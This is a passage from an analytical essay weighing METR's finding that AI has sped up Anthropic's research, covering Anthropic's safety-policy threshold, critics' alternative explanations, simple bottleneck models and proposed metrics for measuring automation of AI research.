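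Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, noted that her estimate of a tenfold uplift agrees surprisingly well with the employees' 12×. The agreement is weaker than it looks because her calculation squares an uncertain number. If AI caused the whole speed-up and algorithms account for half of progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that researchers are working 2.6 to 25 times as fast.

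### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, one of its models crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. In its public August report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In the separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that July's models had already crossed the threshold.

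On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expected progress makes sense in a safety policy, because precautions take time to prepare, but it makes the threshold a poor criterion for resolving a bet, because the company's own forecast can make the answer "yes". The statement is therefore further evidence of what Anthropic believes, and adds little to METR's measurement.

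### What people had expected

METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because, as METR's summary explains, returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for both. The highest speed-up Ryan Greenblatt gave for the year, 1.3×, is at the bottom of METR's range. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely.

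Forecasters who expected AI to be important soon but to help research only modestly this year were therefore wrong about research. *AI 2027* did better, since it predicted a speed-up of this size in early 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have published a figure for research speed inside AI companies, so nobody can grade them on it.

### Other reasons for the steeper line

Some people who looked at the public data came to accept the acceleration. Rodriguez mentions the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who set out to cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced. Critics mostly argue about the acceleration's size and cause.

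The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the first Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in a similar way and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep fit the data quite well. METR also got a speedup of 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Ord that the scores were the only part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion.

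The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up about twofold in late 2025 but suggests a different cause. OpenAI's progress had a similar speedup in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were far too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up that year, so perhaps the company got the same one-time benefit later.

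The analysis by nostalgebraist seriously challenges METR's reasoning about causes. METR doubted that a breakthrough could explain such a lasting change, but OpenAI's steeper trend continued for a long time after 2024. However, nostalgebraist used only public scores, while METR had also seen records of the research itself.

In 2027, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line if a new training method caused the change. If AI's help is the main cause, the line should instead steepen again as the models improve, and other companies that rely heavily on agents should see a second break. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. OpenAI's 17% is closer to what nostalgebraist would predict.

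Naam's objection that benchmarks miss how messy real work is could apply here too, though he used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures. METR agrees that the index may exaggerate the gains by favouring tasks that are easy to check. But the index may also miss some gains, since AI's scores on mathematics tests had not risen much faster even as AI began to solve famous open problems.

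### Whether a doubling can decide

Even if METR is exactly right, all four of the Georgetown workshop's models allow for a doubling. The next table compares two simple models in which algorithms account for half of progress and computing power stays on trend. In one, faster researchers can partly make up for scarce experiments, as in Cotra's formula. In the other, a quarter of the work on algorithms consists of experiments that can't go faster.

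| Researchers' speed | Pace of AI progress if speed can make up for scarce experiments | Pace if a quarter of the research can't go faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 4× | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| 9× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 25× | 3.0× | 2.3× |
| 100× | 5.5× | 2.4× |
| No limit | No limit | 2.5× |

Both models give exactly 2× when researchers are nine times as fast, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 at that point. They diverge only later. Both are simplified and leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lower the figures in both columns.

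A doubling of overall progress counts against stronger bottlenecks. If half of the research could never go faster, algorithmic progress could at most double in speed, and overall progress could reach only 1.5×. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly thinks the result rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but not a shortage of computing power that sets in later, which he has always considered more plausible. METR's lower figure of 1.3× would not rule out even the stronger views.

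Davidson also brought forward his date for AI automating all AI research by a lot, because AI is already better at the work, and improving faster, than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, a separate conclusion that people tend to confuse with the first. Some new algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow whenever companies couldn't increase the computing power they use for training. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this answer, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

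### Measurements that would tell the two apart

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers. They stress that no single metric is reliable and recommend using several together. The paper covers oversight and safety as well as speed, but several of the metrics are relevant to whether there will be an explosion or gains will level off.

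The most useful measure is probably how a company divides its computing power between AI agents and experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, an extra agent adds little, so we should expect the company to start moving computing power from agents to experiments. If it keeps giving agents a larger share and its models keep improving faster, experiments aren't yet an important bottleneck. The share of research spending that goes to equipment rather than people is less informative on its own. It could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because computing power for experiments has become scarce, and these explanations have opposite implications for the pace of research.

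Records of how researchers spend their time would help show whether human judgement, the other suspected bottleneck, is limiting progress. If AI is overcoming this bottleneck, researchers should spend less time choosing ideas and checking results, without the research getting worse. If the gains from AI are levelling off, those tasks should take up a growing share of their time. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. This is close to the delegation of authority to AI that Narayanan told Cotra would change his mind.

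Randomised trials can compare people with and without AI, though METR's experience shows how hard it is to get anyone to work without it. A company could instead randomly assign whole teams to use this year's model or last year's. Far fewer people should refuse. The difference between models also matters more to a forecast, because it shows how quickly uplift is growing.

Companies could collect the figures on staff, computing power and spending fairly easily. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. This would partly address McCandlish's worry about helping rivals. But totals would hide the differences between companies, which are the best evidence on whether agents or a new training method caused Anthropic's acceleration. An auditor with access to each company's figures could compare them without publishing them.

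The measurements also have to become more precise. In the two models above, making researchers 25 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by 3.0 in one and 2.3 in the other. METR's current range of 1.3 to 3 includes both. Before the next assessment, METR and its critics could write down the pace they expect by a given date and how much each result would change their forecasts. They should also agree on how to adjust for unusually large training runs, since that choice accounts for much of the difference between Ord's 1.4 and METR's 2.
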